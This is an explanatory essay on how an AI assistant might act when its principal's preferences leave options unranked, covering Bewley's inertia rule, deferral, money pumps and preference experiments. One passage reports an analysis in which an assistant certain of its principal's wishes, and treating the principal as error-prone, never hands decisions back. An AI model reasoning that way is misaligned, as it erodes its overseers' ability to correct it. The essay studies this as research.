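# Should an AI assistant leave things as they are when its principal's preferences do not rank the options?

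## What does it mean for preferences to be silent, and what is the inertia rule?

An AI assistant is a software system that acts for a person or group, called its principal. It might book travel, answer a company's customers, edit files, or move money between accounts. No principal can write instructions for every situation, so the assistant has to fill gaps by working out what the principal would prefer. This is usually straightforward. For example, someone who asks for a cheap hotel near the station also wants a door that locks, and doesn't need to say so.

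A principal could fully understand two options and still prefer neither. The principal's preferences are then silent, meaning that they do not rank the options, and better guesses about the principal will not produce a ranking. The assistant must still do something, even if that is leaving things as they are. In 1986 the Yale economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule for people in this position, the inertia rule, under which someone who cannot compare a change with the present state of affairs stays put and moves only for something clearly better. Whether an assistant should follow this rule on someone else's behalf depends a good deal on exactly what the rule requires.

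### Completeness and how it fails

A preference relation records, for pairs of options, which one a person prefers or whether the person holds them equally good. Decision theorists usually assume that the relation is transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z) and complete (it ranks every pair of options as better, worse or equal). Under these and some technical assumptions, they can assign each option a number, its utility, with higher numbers for better options. Bales, Cohen and Handfield explain in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that this requires completeness because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no numbers can represent an unranked pair. Standard decision theory ranks actions by their probability-weighted utility, so it gives no advice to a person whose preferences have such a gap.

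Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, meaning that neither option is preferred and the two are not equally good. Bales and colleagues illustrate this with someone who is torn between bowling and a picnic, then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. The picnic is now slightly worse than it was. If the two outings had been equally good before, the person should now prefer bowling, because whatever is worse than one of two equally good options is also worse than the other. But some people would still be torn, and it is hard to call them irrational for that. For them, the two outings were never equally good.

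Philosophers call this reasoning the small improvement argument, and it normally works by improving an option. If neither A nor B is better than the other, and a slightly improved version of A is still not better than B, then A and B are incomparable rather than equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the best-known case, Joseph Raz's choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, in which a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Ruth Chang named the argument, but R. Duncan Luce had already published a version for preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

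In everyday speech, "I'm indifferent" can mean either that two options are equally good or that they are incomparable, and an assistant should act differently in each case. A principal who thinks two flights are equally good has a reason to switch as soon as one airline adds a free coffee, but a principal who finds them incomparable may not. An assistant that treated every missing preference as a tie would therefore let trivial improvements decide serious matters.

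A preference can also be unknown, meaning that the principal has a ranking but the assistant has not learned it. For example, a traveller may sleep badly on night trains but never have mentioned it. To the assistant, this traveller may look the same as one with no preference. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into how a system learns from human comparisons. An expert compares two courses of behaviour and can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. According to the paper, an expert may answer "incomparable" because of missing data, an ambiguous request or some irrationality, or because the expert sees a conflict between the alternatives themselves. The paper's mathematics covers only real conflict, and practical methods,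 also according to the paper, discard "incomparable" answers without separating these causes.

Some philosophers doubt that incomparability exists. One objection is that the small improvement test reveals only our ignorance: one career is in fact better, or the two are equal, and we cannot see which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sides with the majority of philosophers, who reject this explanation, and uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student could perfectly forecast what he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, Wang holds, the choice would stay hard. This is an appeal to intuition, and Wang does not try to refute the opposing view. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises a different objection, that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness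 in the words "better than", much as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang holds that many such pairs do stand in a positive relation, which she calls parity, a fourth besides better, worse and equal.

Whether the comparison is vague or the options are on a par matters less for an assistant than one might expect, because in either case there is no fact about which option is better for it to discover. The possibility of ignorance matters more. If silent preferences are really preferences that even the principal has not discovered, spending time helping the principal think might reveal an answer.

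### Admissible weightings

Most unranked pairs arise because a person has more than one aim and no exact rate for trading them off. One of Wang's lighter examples is the choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Lisbon is cheaper, Barcelona has Gaudí's buildings, and a person could reasonably give slightly more weight to either the money or the architecture. Wang borrows the idea that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the person to a jury in which each juror holds one of the permissible rankings.

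This picture translates directly into arithmetic. Call each way of trading off the principal's aims that the principal's values permit an admissible weighting. With two aims, say cheapness and comfort, a weighting is a number w between 0 and 1, and it gives option x the score

V_w(x) = w × cheapness(x) + (1 − w) × comfort(x).

The principal prefers x to y exactly when V_w(x) is greater than V_w(y) for every admissible w. If the two scores are equal for every admissible w, the principal is indifferent. In every other case the pair is unranked. A principal with a single admissible weighting has complete preferences, and adding weightings to the set can only remove rankings.

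A cruder test, which economists call Pareto dominance, would count one option as better than another only when it does at least as well on every aim and better on at least one. This leaves far too much unranked. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, because having the cake does better on the aim of eating cake, yet nobody finds the choice hard. A set of admissible weightings ranks these options correctly because it excludes weightings that no sane person would hold. Drago and colleagues define clear preference by dominance across several utilities, which is equivalent to using admissible weightings if each utility is the score under one admissible weighting instead of the score on one raw aim.

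Wang also sketches how a machine could use the idea, but has not built one. The machine would contain several reward models, which score options using slightly different weights on the objectives. When all of them score the same option highest, the machine has a preference; when all of them score the options as equal, it is indifferent; when their rankings conflict, the choice is hard. A small improvement to one option will often leave the conflict in place, as the test for incomparability requires.

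### The inertia rule

Under the inertia rule, an assistant keeps the status quo unless some available option is better by every admissible weighting. The status quo is the state or course of events against which one judges a change. What counts as the status quo is disputed, though it is clear in simple cases.

Suppose an assistant has booked a trip that scores 5 for cheapness and 5 for comfort. The principal's values permit a weight of either 0.7 or 0.3 on cheapness. New offers then come in with the following scores, written as (cheapness, comfort).

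| Trip | Score with weight 0.7 | Score with weight 0.3 | Better than the booked trip? | Worse than another offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked: (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| (8, 3) | 6.5 | 4.5 | Unranked | Yes, (8.2, 3.2) |
| (8.2, 3.2) | 6.7 | 4.7 | Unranked | No |
| (6, 5.5) | 5.85 | 5.65 | Yes | No |
| (5.5, 5.2) | 5.41 | 5.29 | Yes | Yes, (6, 5.5) |
| (7, 4.8) | 6.34 | 5.46 | Yes | No |

If (8, 3) is the only offer, the assistant refuses it. Someone who cares mostly about money gains 1.5 points from the swap, someone who cares mostly about comfort loses half a point, and the principal's values allow both attitudes. If the travel company improves the offer slightly, to (8.2, 3.2), both scores rise by 0.2 but the swap is still unranked against the booking, so the two offers are a numerical example of the small improvement test. The company would have to add more than half a point to both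 scores of the original offer before the assistant accepted it. The assistant takes the offer of (6, 5.5) because it beats the booking under both weightings.

Nothing changes if the principal also permits every weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The difference between two scores is a straight-line function of the weight, so a trip that scores higher at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere between them. But the result does depend on where the range ends. The trip (8, 3) scores 3 + 5w, which exceeds 5 once w is above 0.4. If the principal's lowest admissible weight on cheapness had been 0.45, the assistant would have accepted the swap it has just refused. If it had been exactly 0.4, the swap would have tied under that weight and scored higher under the rest, and the assistant would still have refused it under a rule that requires a swap to be better by every weighting. An assistant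 that misjudges the limits of its principal's weights by 0.1 can therefore keep a booking it should have changed, or change one it should have kept.

When several options beat the status quo, a rule of keeping the status quo unless something beats it does not determine which one to take. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, points out this gap in Bewley's assumption. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, credits the basic rule to Bewley and to Michael Mandler and adds that the chosen option must beat the status quo and not be beaten by any other available option. In the table, this rules out (5.5, 5.2), which beats the booking but is beaten by (6, 5.5) under both weightings. It also rules out (8.2, 3.2), which is not beaten by any offer but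 does not beat the booking. Two trips remain, (6, 5.5) and (7, 4.8). If the list of offers is finite and at least one beats the booking, at least one trip will always remain, because any offer that beats an improvement on the booking also beats the booking.

The principal's preferences are also silent between the two remaining options, and the inertia rule cannot choose between them because both are changes. *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) handles this case by giving the chooser an additional, complete ranking to use among options that beat the status quo. In the simplest version, this ranking comes from a single point inside the range. In the trip example, that point might be a weight of 0.5, which favours (7, 4.8) by 5.9 to 5.75. Ortoleva's chooser already has such a ranking and uses it whenever there is no status quo. A principal with incomplete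 preferences has none, so an assistant that settled on 0.5 would be applying an arbitrary convention that does not reflect the principal's values.

Inertia can also lead the assistant to swap the booking for a coin toss between two trips, even though it would refuse either trip directly. Suppose a second trip scores (3, 8), the mirror image of (8, 3). Its scores under the two weightings are 4.5 and 6.5, so the assistant refuses it as well. But a fair coin toss between the two trips averages 5.5 under both weightings, so the assistant should accept the toss if the principal judges gambles by their average score. The Reserve Bank paper draws the general point from Bewley's theory that two gambles that are each incomparable with the status quo can combine into one that beats it. The assistant must also be bound by the result of the toss. If the booking still counts as the status quo after the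 coin lands, the rule forbids the assistant to carry out whichever trip came up.

### From Bewley's investor to an assistant

Bewley was writing about beliefs. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops completeness from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty and adds what he calls the inertia assumption: there is a status quo, and a person accepts an alternative only if it is preferred to the status quo. He meant this to give exact form to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one knows the odds, and uncertainty, where one does not. The Reserve Bank paper restates the preference behind it. A person who cannot settle on one probability distribution considers a whole set of them, and prefers X to Y if and only if

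E_π[U(X)] > E_π[U(Y)] for every distribution π in the set,

where U is utility and E_π is the average computed with the probabilities in π. An investor who thinks the chance of a recession lies anywhere between 10 and 40 per cent will sell a holding only for one that does better on average at every figure in that range. The narrower the range, the more readily the investor trades.

The trip example has the same structure, except that the traveller has no doubt about the trips but many admissible ways to value them, whereas the investor has one set of values and many beliefs about the world. Economists had already allowed for several ways of valuing options when people choose for themselves. Ortoleva notes that his own theory requires an improvement under every belief, while a 2005 theory by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok requires one under several utilities.

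Applying the rule to an assistant extends it further. Investors consult their own beliefs, but an assistant has to estimate which weightings another person's values permit, and that person lives with the result. Much of the economic literature is also descriptive. Ortoleva and Gerasimou want to explain status quo bias, people's well-documented tendency to keep what they have, such as their insurance and pension plans. Explaining why people keep their pension plans does not show that an assistant should keep them on a client's behalf.

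Inertia also does not follow from incompleteness. A person who has no preference between staying and moving could do either without choosing anything worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard called maximization, under which a choice is justified if no other option is better. By that standard, the assistant may keep the booking or swap it for (8.2, 3.2). Inertia is a separate assumption that removes this freedom. According to the Reserve Bank paper, Bewley introduced it to stop a person from making a series of inconsistent choices, and it can also be read as caution about giving up your present position when you cannot tell whether you would be better off. An assistant needs a reason to adopt inertia beyond the gaps in its principal's preferences.

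### Keeping the status quo and deferring

An assistant that leaves things unchanged is different from one that declines to decide. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* (Gerasimou, 2015) illustrates the difference with an example from insurance. If a woman holds policy A and could exchange it for B or C, her status quo is an insurance policy, like the alternatives, so she chooses a policy even if she keeps A. A woman with no insurance who considers all three and buys none has chosen no policy. Gerasimou calls this deferral and gives it a separate rule. A person with no policy chooses an option that is ranked below none of the others and above at least one. If no two options are ranked, the person defers.

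The two rules can give different results for the same trips, such as (5, 5), (8, 3) and (8.2, 3.2). If the traveller has already booked (5, 5), inertia keeps it, since neither alternative beats it. If the traveller has booked nothing, Gerasimou's rule selects (8.2, 3.2), because it beats (8, 3) and nothing beats it, while (5, 5) beats nothing. Without (8, 3), the traveller would defer under Gerasimou's rule. The rule has some support as a description of people. Shoppers drift towards an option when a clearly inferior version of it is next to it, and Gerasimou cites studies, mostly hypothetical questionnaires, in which 20 to 45 per cent of people put off a choice when they could. But the rule is doubtful as advice to an assistant, because the inferior trip gives no information about how (8.2, 3.2) compares with (5, 5), and a travel company could add such decoys on purpose.

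An assistant acts for someone else, so it can hand the decision back to its principal, which is what deferral means from here on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the choice as a game between a human and a robot that must learn the human's preferences, which may be incomplete. The robot can act at once, defer to the human, or do nothing. If it defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off, but the human gets no such turn if the robot does nothing.

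An assistant that asks the traveller about the (8, 3) swap keeps the existing booking while it waits for a reply, so at first the result may look the same as if it had silently refused the swap. But a traveller who is asked can still accept the cheaper trip if they reply before the offer lapses.

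## Can an assistant tell a missing preference from an unknown one?

The traveller has booked a trip that scores 5 for cheapness and 5 for comfort, and could swap it for one that scores 8 for cheapness and 3 for comfort. Suppose the traveller gives cheapness a weight of 0.7 but has never said so. The assistant doesn't know this preference, but could learn with a single question that the swap is worth 1.5 points. Now suppose instead that the traveller's values permit any weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Then there is no single weight for the assistant to discover by asking. If the traveller says "take it" just to be done with the matter, the assistant may conclude that the weight on cheapness is above 0.4, the point at which the swap becomes better, and apply that to every later trip.

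An assistant that mistakes an unknown preference for a missing one can therefore keep a booking that the traveller would gladly have changed. If it treats a missing preference as unknown, it bothers the traveller with a question and then draws a false conclusion about their preferences from the reply.

### Scores, Pareto fronts and entropy

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot notice when two options are incomparable, and calls this the Identification Problem. Wang considers optimisers, systems that choose the best option according to some measure, and examines the quantities they could use as a warning sign of incomparability.

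The usual method combines all the aims into one weighted score. A self-driving car's planning software, for example, picks a path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and engineers tune the weights on test scenarios. Each path gets a single number, so for any two paths, either one is better or they tie. A tie is a poor substitute for incomparability, because any small improvement to one option breaks it. With a weight of exactly 0.4 on cheapness, the booking ties with (8, 3) but scores below (8.2, 3.2).

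Designers can avoid fixing the weights by computing a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies on how far a donated organ should travel, identified the dominated ones, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This is a sensible use of a front, but options can be on it for very different reasons. A trip that scores (5.1, 0) shares a front with the booking because it is slightly cheaper, although both of the traveller's weightings rank it far lower. Equally good options can also share a front. One person may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another finds them incomparable, and the front is the same for both people.

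Policy entropy measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the actions it could take. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which gives 1 bit for an even split and about 0.47 bits for a split of 10 to 90. It is tempting to read a high value as the sign of a hard choice. But a system can also split its probabilities evenly because it lacks information or because the options are equally good, and Wang points out that entropy is the same in all these cases. Perplexity, a related measure for language models, has the same defect.

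Language models complicate the argument because they can write that a choice is hard. Wang replies that a model which does this is predicting text about a decision, not weighing its own aims. But a correct label would be useful to the traveller however the model arrived at it. Wang also raises a more practical doubt about where correct labels would come from. Records of behaviour rarely distinguish incomparability from equality or uncertainty, few people are familiar with the concept of incomparability, and a small group of experts could not speak for everyone else. Wang did not test how well any model labels hard choices, so the Identification Problem is based on reasoning about how these systems work rather than on a measured failure.

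### An ensemble that must be unanimous

Wang's proposed remedy, the machine with several reward models, is a kind of ensemble. Most ensembles act on a vote of their models, but this one prefers one option to another only if all its models do. With two models that put weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on cheapness, it gives the same results as the traveller's set of admissible weightings. It prefers (6, 5.5) to the booking, but its models disagree about how (8, 3) and (8.2, 3.2) each compare with the booking.

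The verdicts match because the two tests are the same, provided that each model applies one admissible weighting and the models include both ends of the range. But Wang has the models vote on which option is best, which can hide agreement about the lower-ranked options. If the traveller could also take the (5.1, 0) trip, both models would rank it last, and the assistant should discard it even though the models disagree about which trip is best. Comparing the options pair by pair fixes this. A more serious problem arises if the ensemble lacks a weighting that the traveller permits, because it may then indicate a preference that the traveller does not have.

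Nobody knows how well this would work in practice. Wang expects the ensemble to be slower and more expensive than a single model and gives no method for finding the range of weights a particular person's values permit.

Even if the ensemble were built, a split vote could not distinguish a missing preference from an unknown one, though it can distinguish a hard choice from a tie. Wang contrasts the ensemble, which assumes that no correct weights exist, with robust optimisation, a method for acting well when correct weights exist but are unknown. This difference does not show up in the scores. The models give the (8, 3) trip 6.5 and 4.5 whether they represent two weightings that the traveller permits or two guesses at the one weighting that the traveller holds.

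To tell a missing preference from an unknown one, the assistant needs evidence about the traveller, such as how the traveller's answers change as the offer improves. Suppose the travel company adds the same amount, d, to both scores of the (8, 3) trip. A traveller with a single weight of 0.7 switches from refusing to accepting at d = −1.5. A traveller whose values permit any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 cannot rank the trips when d is between −1.5 and 0.5. This test works only if the traveller is allowed to answer "I can't compare them".

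### What forced comparisons do to the data

A common way to train a language model is to show people two of its answers, require them to pick the one they prefer, and fit a reward model to their choices. Benavoli and colleagues work out what these choices look like when a perfectly rational person finds the two answers incomparable.

They assume that the person has two utilities, one for each aim, and settles a forced comparison by combining them with a weight w. The person has no fixed weight, so w varies from one comparison to the next around a typical value t. The mathematics draws it from a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, and a number s controls how tightly the draws cluster around t. Write D₁ and D₂ for how much better x is than y on each aim. When s is large, the probability that the person picks x is approximately

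Φ( [tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂] / [τ|D₁ − D₂|] ), with τ = √(t(1 − t)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

The (8, 3) trip is 3 points better than the booking on cheapness and 2 points worse on comfort. If t is 0.5 and s is 25, then τ is 0.1, the fraction equals 1, and the traveller accepts the swap about 84 per cent of the time. The same traveller accepts (6, 5.5), which is better than the booking on both aims, practically every time.

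Anyone who saw only these answers would probably conclude that the traveller prefers the cheaper trip and makes a mistake about one time in six. The formula matches a standard model of a noisy chooser, who has one utility and makes random errors, except that here the noise depends on how much the two aims conflict. This misreading could make an assistant less willing to accept supervision. In the paper's analysis, an assistant that is certain what its principal wants and sees the principal as error-prone never finds it best to hand a decision back.

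People also answer at random when two options are too close in value to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues treat this as a separate case, and their formulas imply a way to distinguish it from conflict. Suppose the differences between the trips were ten times larger, so that the swap gained 30 points on cheapness and lost 20 on comfort. The fraction in the formula would not change, so the conflicted traveller would still refuse about 16 per cent of the time, while a traveller who only had trouble telling similar options apart would hardly ever reverse a choice. But an assistant can run this check only if it already knows how the options score on each aim.

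Benavoli and colleagues conclude that alignment based on forced comparisons is flawed from the start, but their proof supports a narrower claim about the answers of people who choose with a shifting weight. The paper cites other mechanisms with a similar effect, but it does not measure how often real annotators face incomparable answers. If this is rare, the damage may be small. A developer can't tell how common it is from the rate of reversals, because error and conflict can both produce a split of 84 to 16.

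The paper proposes letting people decline to rank options. In a simulation, an artificial chooser returned both options whenever its two hidden utilities disagreed. A learning method recovered both utilities from 100 of the chooser's choices among 60 options, except for differences of scale that don't affect any choice. Real people may find it harder to report that they have no ranking. Wang doubts that most respondents could reliably tell "incomparable" from "equally good" or "not sure", even if a form had a box for each.

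### What people do when they can decline

Experimenters can avoid this doubt by observing what people will pay for, which doesn't require anyone to understand the concept. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to count two options as incomparable whenever a person will pay a small amount to postpone choosing between them. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues used a similar idea to test whether people choose more consistently when they are not forced to choose.

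Their participants, at the University of St Andrews, saw 26 menus of two to five headsets that were similar in price but hard to compare. One group had to choose from every menu, and the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each person, and everyone had to make a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had postponed paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

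About 35 per cent of those who could postpone did so at least once. Among the 128 people who had to choose, 57 per cent never contradicted themselves, compared with 71 per cent of the 154 who could postpone. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are pooled, but not in either one alone. It also overstates how much more consistent the second group was, because people who skip menus have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus, which reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4.

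A personality questionnaire provides better evidence. Among the people who had to choose, 70 per cent of the most decisive third were fully consistent, against 47 per cent of the most indecisive third. Skipped menus cannot explain this difference, since nobody in that group could skip any. Among those who could postpone, the indecisive were about as consistent as the decisive. We would expect this pattern if forced answers from people without a preference were adding contradictions to the data. But the result may not extend to every kind of choice. In a third experiment, which used money lotteries instead of headsets, forced and unforced choosers did not differ significantly overall.

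A person who picks x today and y tomorrow might also be indifferent. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes Davidson and Marschak's 1959 warning that treating every such inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) designed an experiment in which indifference and indecision lead to different behaviour. Participants saw 50 menus made from six pairs of £10 gift cards and could select as many pairs from each menu as they liked. Those in the free-choice group could also postpone choosing.

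The payments gave people a reason to be honest. Anyone who had selected every pair on the menu drawn at the end received one of those pairs at random and the full £2.40 in cash, so a person who found all the pairs equally good lost nothing by selecting them all. Postponing reduced the cash to £2.10, and switching to a pair they had not selected reduced it to £1.20. In Gerasimou's dominant choice model, a person is indifferent between two options if they select both or neither whenever both are available, and select both on some menus. They are indecisive if they never select either option when the other is available.

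Gerasimou analysed 273 people and counted a model as a good fit if a person's choices were within 10 per cent of its predictions. In his latest summary of the results, Gerasimou (2026) reports that standard utility maximisation best explained 33 per cent of people and models with incomplete preferences another 22 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the latter group showed indifference and indecision as separate patterns. But about 45 per cent of people fitted none of the models well. The separation is less certain for people who never postponed, because a second model infers their indecision from reversals. Gerasimou notes that the same behaviour would fit someone who was never indifferent.

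Other researchers have looked for incomplete preferences in people's willingness to let chance decide. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Cettolin and Riedl, who offered people a lottery with known odds, a bet with unknown odds, or a random pick between the two. Half the participants chose the random pick more than once, which complete preferences could not explain in that sequence of choices. In a follow-up, about half of these participants would never pay for the random pick, which fits Bewley's model of indecisive beliefs. About a third always would, which suggests that they liked randomising for its own sake. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment to separate the rival explanations and found that most such mixing reflects stochastic choice (roughly, a random component in people's choices) and only a small share reflects incomplete preferences. An assistant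 should therefore not infer that a preference is missing just because its principal is willing to toss a coin.

### Written instructions and past choices

An assistant can also learn an unknown preference without asking about it directly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of informing an AI agent about a person's attitude to risk. They had 267 American adults choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. Next, the participants made 13 similar choices themselves, and the researchers checked how many of these an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could predict.

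An agent predicted 74 per cent of the new choices when it saw the 13 earlier ones, 71 per cent when it saw the written instructions, and 65 per cent when it had no information about the person. Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the written instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's choices, an agent using those instructions reached 73 per cent, so the instructions people wrote had left out preferences that were visible in their behaviour. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56 per cent delegated to that agent, which is not significantly different from guessing.

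These differences are small. Written instructions were a better guide than past choices for 28 per cent of people, and the two methods tied for another 27 per cent. The experiment also shows how easy it is to confuse missing preferences with unknown ones. The agent that saw past choices predicted 99 per cent of answers to easy questions but only 69 per cent of answers to hard ones. Some of the errors on hard questions may reflect preferences that the agent failed to learn, while others may come from people who had no preference and would have answered differently a minute later. Ellis and Huang required a choice on every question, so their match rates cannot separate the two.

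### Is it only ignorance or haste?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that any preference was missing, because people who postpone may lack information or may not have thought for long enough. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite, called incompleteness "tentative" if it comes from limited information and "assertive" if it comes from an unresolved conflict of values. If all incompleteness were tentative, an assistant would only need to wait or ask better questions, and would never need a rule for missing preferences.

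The headset experiments give some evidence against the objection that people postpone to get information. In the first, people could try on the headsets before making their final choice, so postponing might have been a way to learn more. In the second, they learned nothing new by waiting, yet the researchers found no significant difference in how often people postponed. The gift-card experiment makes haste an unlikely explanation, because nobody could collect their reward and leave within the first 50 minutes. Gerasimou also found that people who took longer to decide were less consistent on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if haste were the explanation.

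Reflection seems to settle some cases. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent as the session went on, without receiving any new information. They call people who postpone but never contradict themselves "not-yet-rational", since someone with incomplete preferences can fill the gaps later. But a traveller who could not rank two trips on Monday and firmly prefers one by Friday may not have had that preference all along. Wang holds that people can resolve a hard choice by changing what they care about, in which case thinking it over created the preference.

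Some philosophers attribute all incomparability to ignorance. No experiment on choices could refute them, because a preference that stays hidden through every question and every delay produces the same behaviour as no preference. For the same reason, an assistant cannot use their view to decide what to do.

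## Why leave things alone rather than pick arbitrarily?

An assistant that finds no preference to act on still has to answer the travel company. Tossing a coin is harmless for a single decision, since neither trip is better than the other, but it becomes a problem when the assistant settles a series of decisions this way.

### How coin tosses can add up to a loss

Suppose the assistant holds the (5, 5) booking and tosses a coin whenever the traveller's two weightings, 0.7 and 0.3 on cheapness, disagree about an offer. The company offers (8, 3), which scores 6.5 and 4.5 against the booking's 5 and 5. The coin comes up heads, so the assistant swaps. The company then offers (4.8, 4.8), which scores 4.8 under both weightings. The weightings disagree again, because 4.8 is less than 6.5 but more than 4.5. The coin comes up heads again, and the assistant swaps. The traveller now has a trip that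 is worse than the original booking under both weightings, although neither swap was worse under both.

The chance of two heads in a row is one in four. A company that can repeat its offers will do better than that, because an assistant that tosses a fresh coin each time has only a 1 in 32 chance of refusing the same swap five times in a row. The company could then offer (8, 3) again, followed by (4.6, 4.6). Economists call a sequence like this a money pump, because the other party can take a little more in every round.

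Inertia prevents this by refusing the first swap. To see that it always works, let x₀ be the original booking and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the trips that the assistant holds after each offer. At every step, the assistant either refuses, so that xₖ is the same trip as xₖ₋₁, or accepts a trip that scores higher under every admissible weighting. In both cases, for every admissible w,

V_w(xₖ) ≥ V_w(xₖ₋₁), and therefore V_w(xₙ) ≥ V_w(xₙ₋₁) ≥ … ≥ V_w(x₀).

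The last trip would be worse than the first only if it scored lower under every admissible weighting, and it does not score lower under any. The assistant only has to compare each offer with what it currently holds, without foresight or memory. The proof assumes that the traveller's values stay within the original range. If they narrow, the result still holds, but if they move outside it, an earlier improvement may turn out to have been a loss. The proof also covers only the trips that the assistant held, not the offers it turned down, and the drawbacks of inertia come from turning down offers.

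Without numerical scores, the same argument works only if preferences are transitive. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" is transitive. If they are right, an assistant could accept a series of improvements and end up with something worse than it started with. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) replies that rational agents may regard some of the options as incommensurate, and will then reasonably keep the status quo as a rule of thumb to avoid poor choices among them.

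### Mandler's defence of the status quo

The economist Michael Mandler bases a general defence of inertia on this kind of guarantee. In *Economics without Preferences*, he argues that people who cannot rank their options risk the goals they can identify, such as greater wealth, if they choose arbitrarily. He considers keeping the status quo the most obvious way to remove this risk. In *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), he adds that someone who does this can break the usual axioms of rational choice without being left worse off.

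In the trips example, an inert assistant will swap (4.8, 4.8) for (5, 5), but it will not swap (8, 3) for (5, 5) or (4.8, 4.8) for (8, 3). An observer who read each decision as a preference would conclude that the traveller's preferences form a circle: (5, 5) over (4.8, 4.8), (4.8, 4.8) over (8, 3), and (8, 3) over (5, 5). But nobody can exploit this circle, because the assistant keeps what it has whenever it refuses a swap, so it never trades all the way round it.

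Inertia also makes the assistant require more to leave a trip than it would give up to get it. The company must add more than 0.5 to both scores of the new trip to move the assistant from (5, 5) to (8, 3), and more than 1.5 to move it from (8, 3) to (5, 5). An assistant with a single weight of 0.5 would need an extra 0.5 to leave (8, 3), but would give up the same 0.5 to get there. Behavioural economists have long observed that people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. They call this the endowment effect and usually treat it as a mistake. Mandler regards it as a result of rational choice by people whose preferences are incomplete.

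This defends inertia against the charge of irrationality but does not yet show that other ways of choosing are worse. Mandler himself mentions one alternative, choosing the plan whose worst case is best. An assistant that judged each trip by its lower score would also refuse (8, 3), whose lower score is 4.5. If it started with (8, 3), it would switch to (5, 5), unlike an inert assistant. It too could never end up with a trip worse than its starting one under both weightings, because such a trip would also have a worse lower score.

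### Selecting instead of randomising

Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, proved that a person who systematically randomises between options they cannot compare, for example by tossing a coin, may make a chain of decisions that loses money. They can avoid these losses by deliberately selecting an option instead. A person who is indifferent between the options loses nothing by randomising.

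The trips show why indifference is different. A traveller with a single weight of 0.4 on cheapness considers (5, 5) and (8, 3) equally good. If a coin toss moves this traveller to (8, 3), then (4.8, 4.8) is still worse than the current trip, so the assistant refuses it. When options are incomparable, the assistant loses this protection by giving up the booking, because an offer can be worse than the booking without being worse than the trip that replaced it.

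Deliberate selection restores the protection against ending up worse off, and it need not favour the status quo. Suppose the assistant always uses 0.5 as the weight on cheapness. It accepts (8, 3) in place of (5, 5), because the score rises from 5 to 5.5, and then refuses (4.8, 4.8), which scores only 4.8. This is safe for the reason given in the earlier proof: an outcome is worse only if it scores lower under every admissible weighting, and the score under this one never falls. Any other fixed weight between 0.3 and 0.7 would also work. Even flipping a coin is safe if the assistant remembers that it gave up (5, 5) and refuses anything worse. The argument from sequences therefore rules out careless randomising, but it does not show that the assistant should leave things alone.

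An inert assistant never lowers the traveller's score under any admissible weighting, whereas the assistant that uses a fixed weight of 0.5 and takes (8, 3) lowers a comfort-minded traveller's score by 0.5. But avoiding money pumps does not require a guarantee this strong, and to keep it the inert assistant refuses a swap that would have raised a thrifty traveller's score by 1.5. Someone who defends inertia has to explain why the possible loss of 0.5 should outweigh the possible gain of 1.5.

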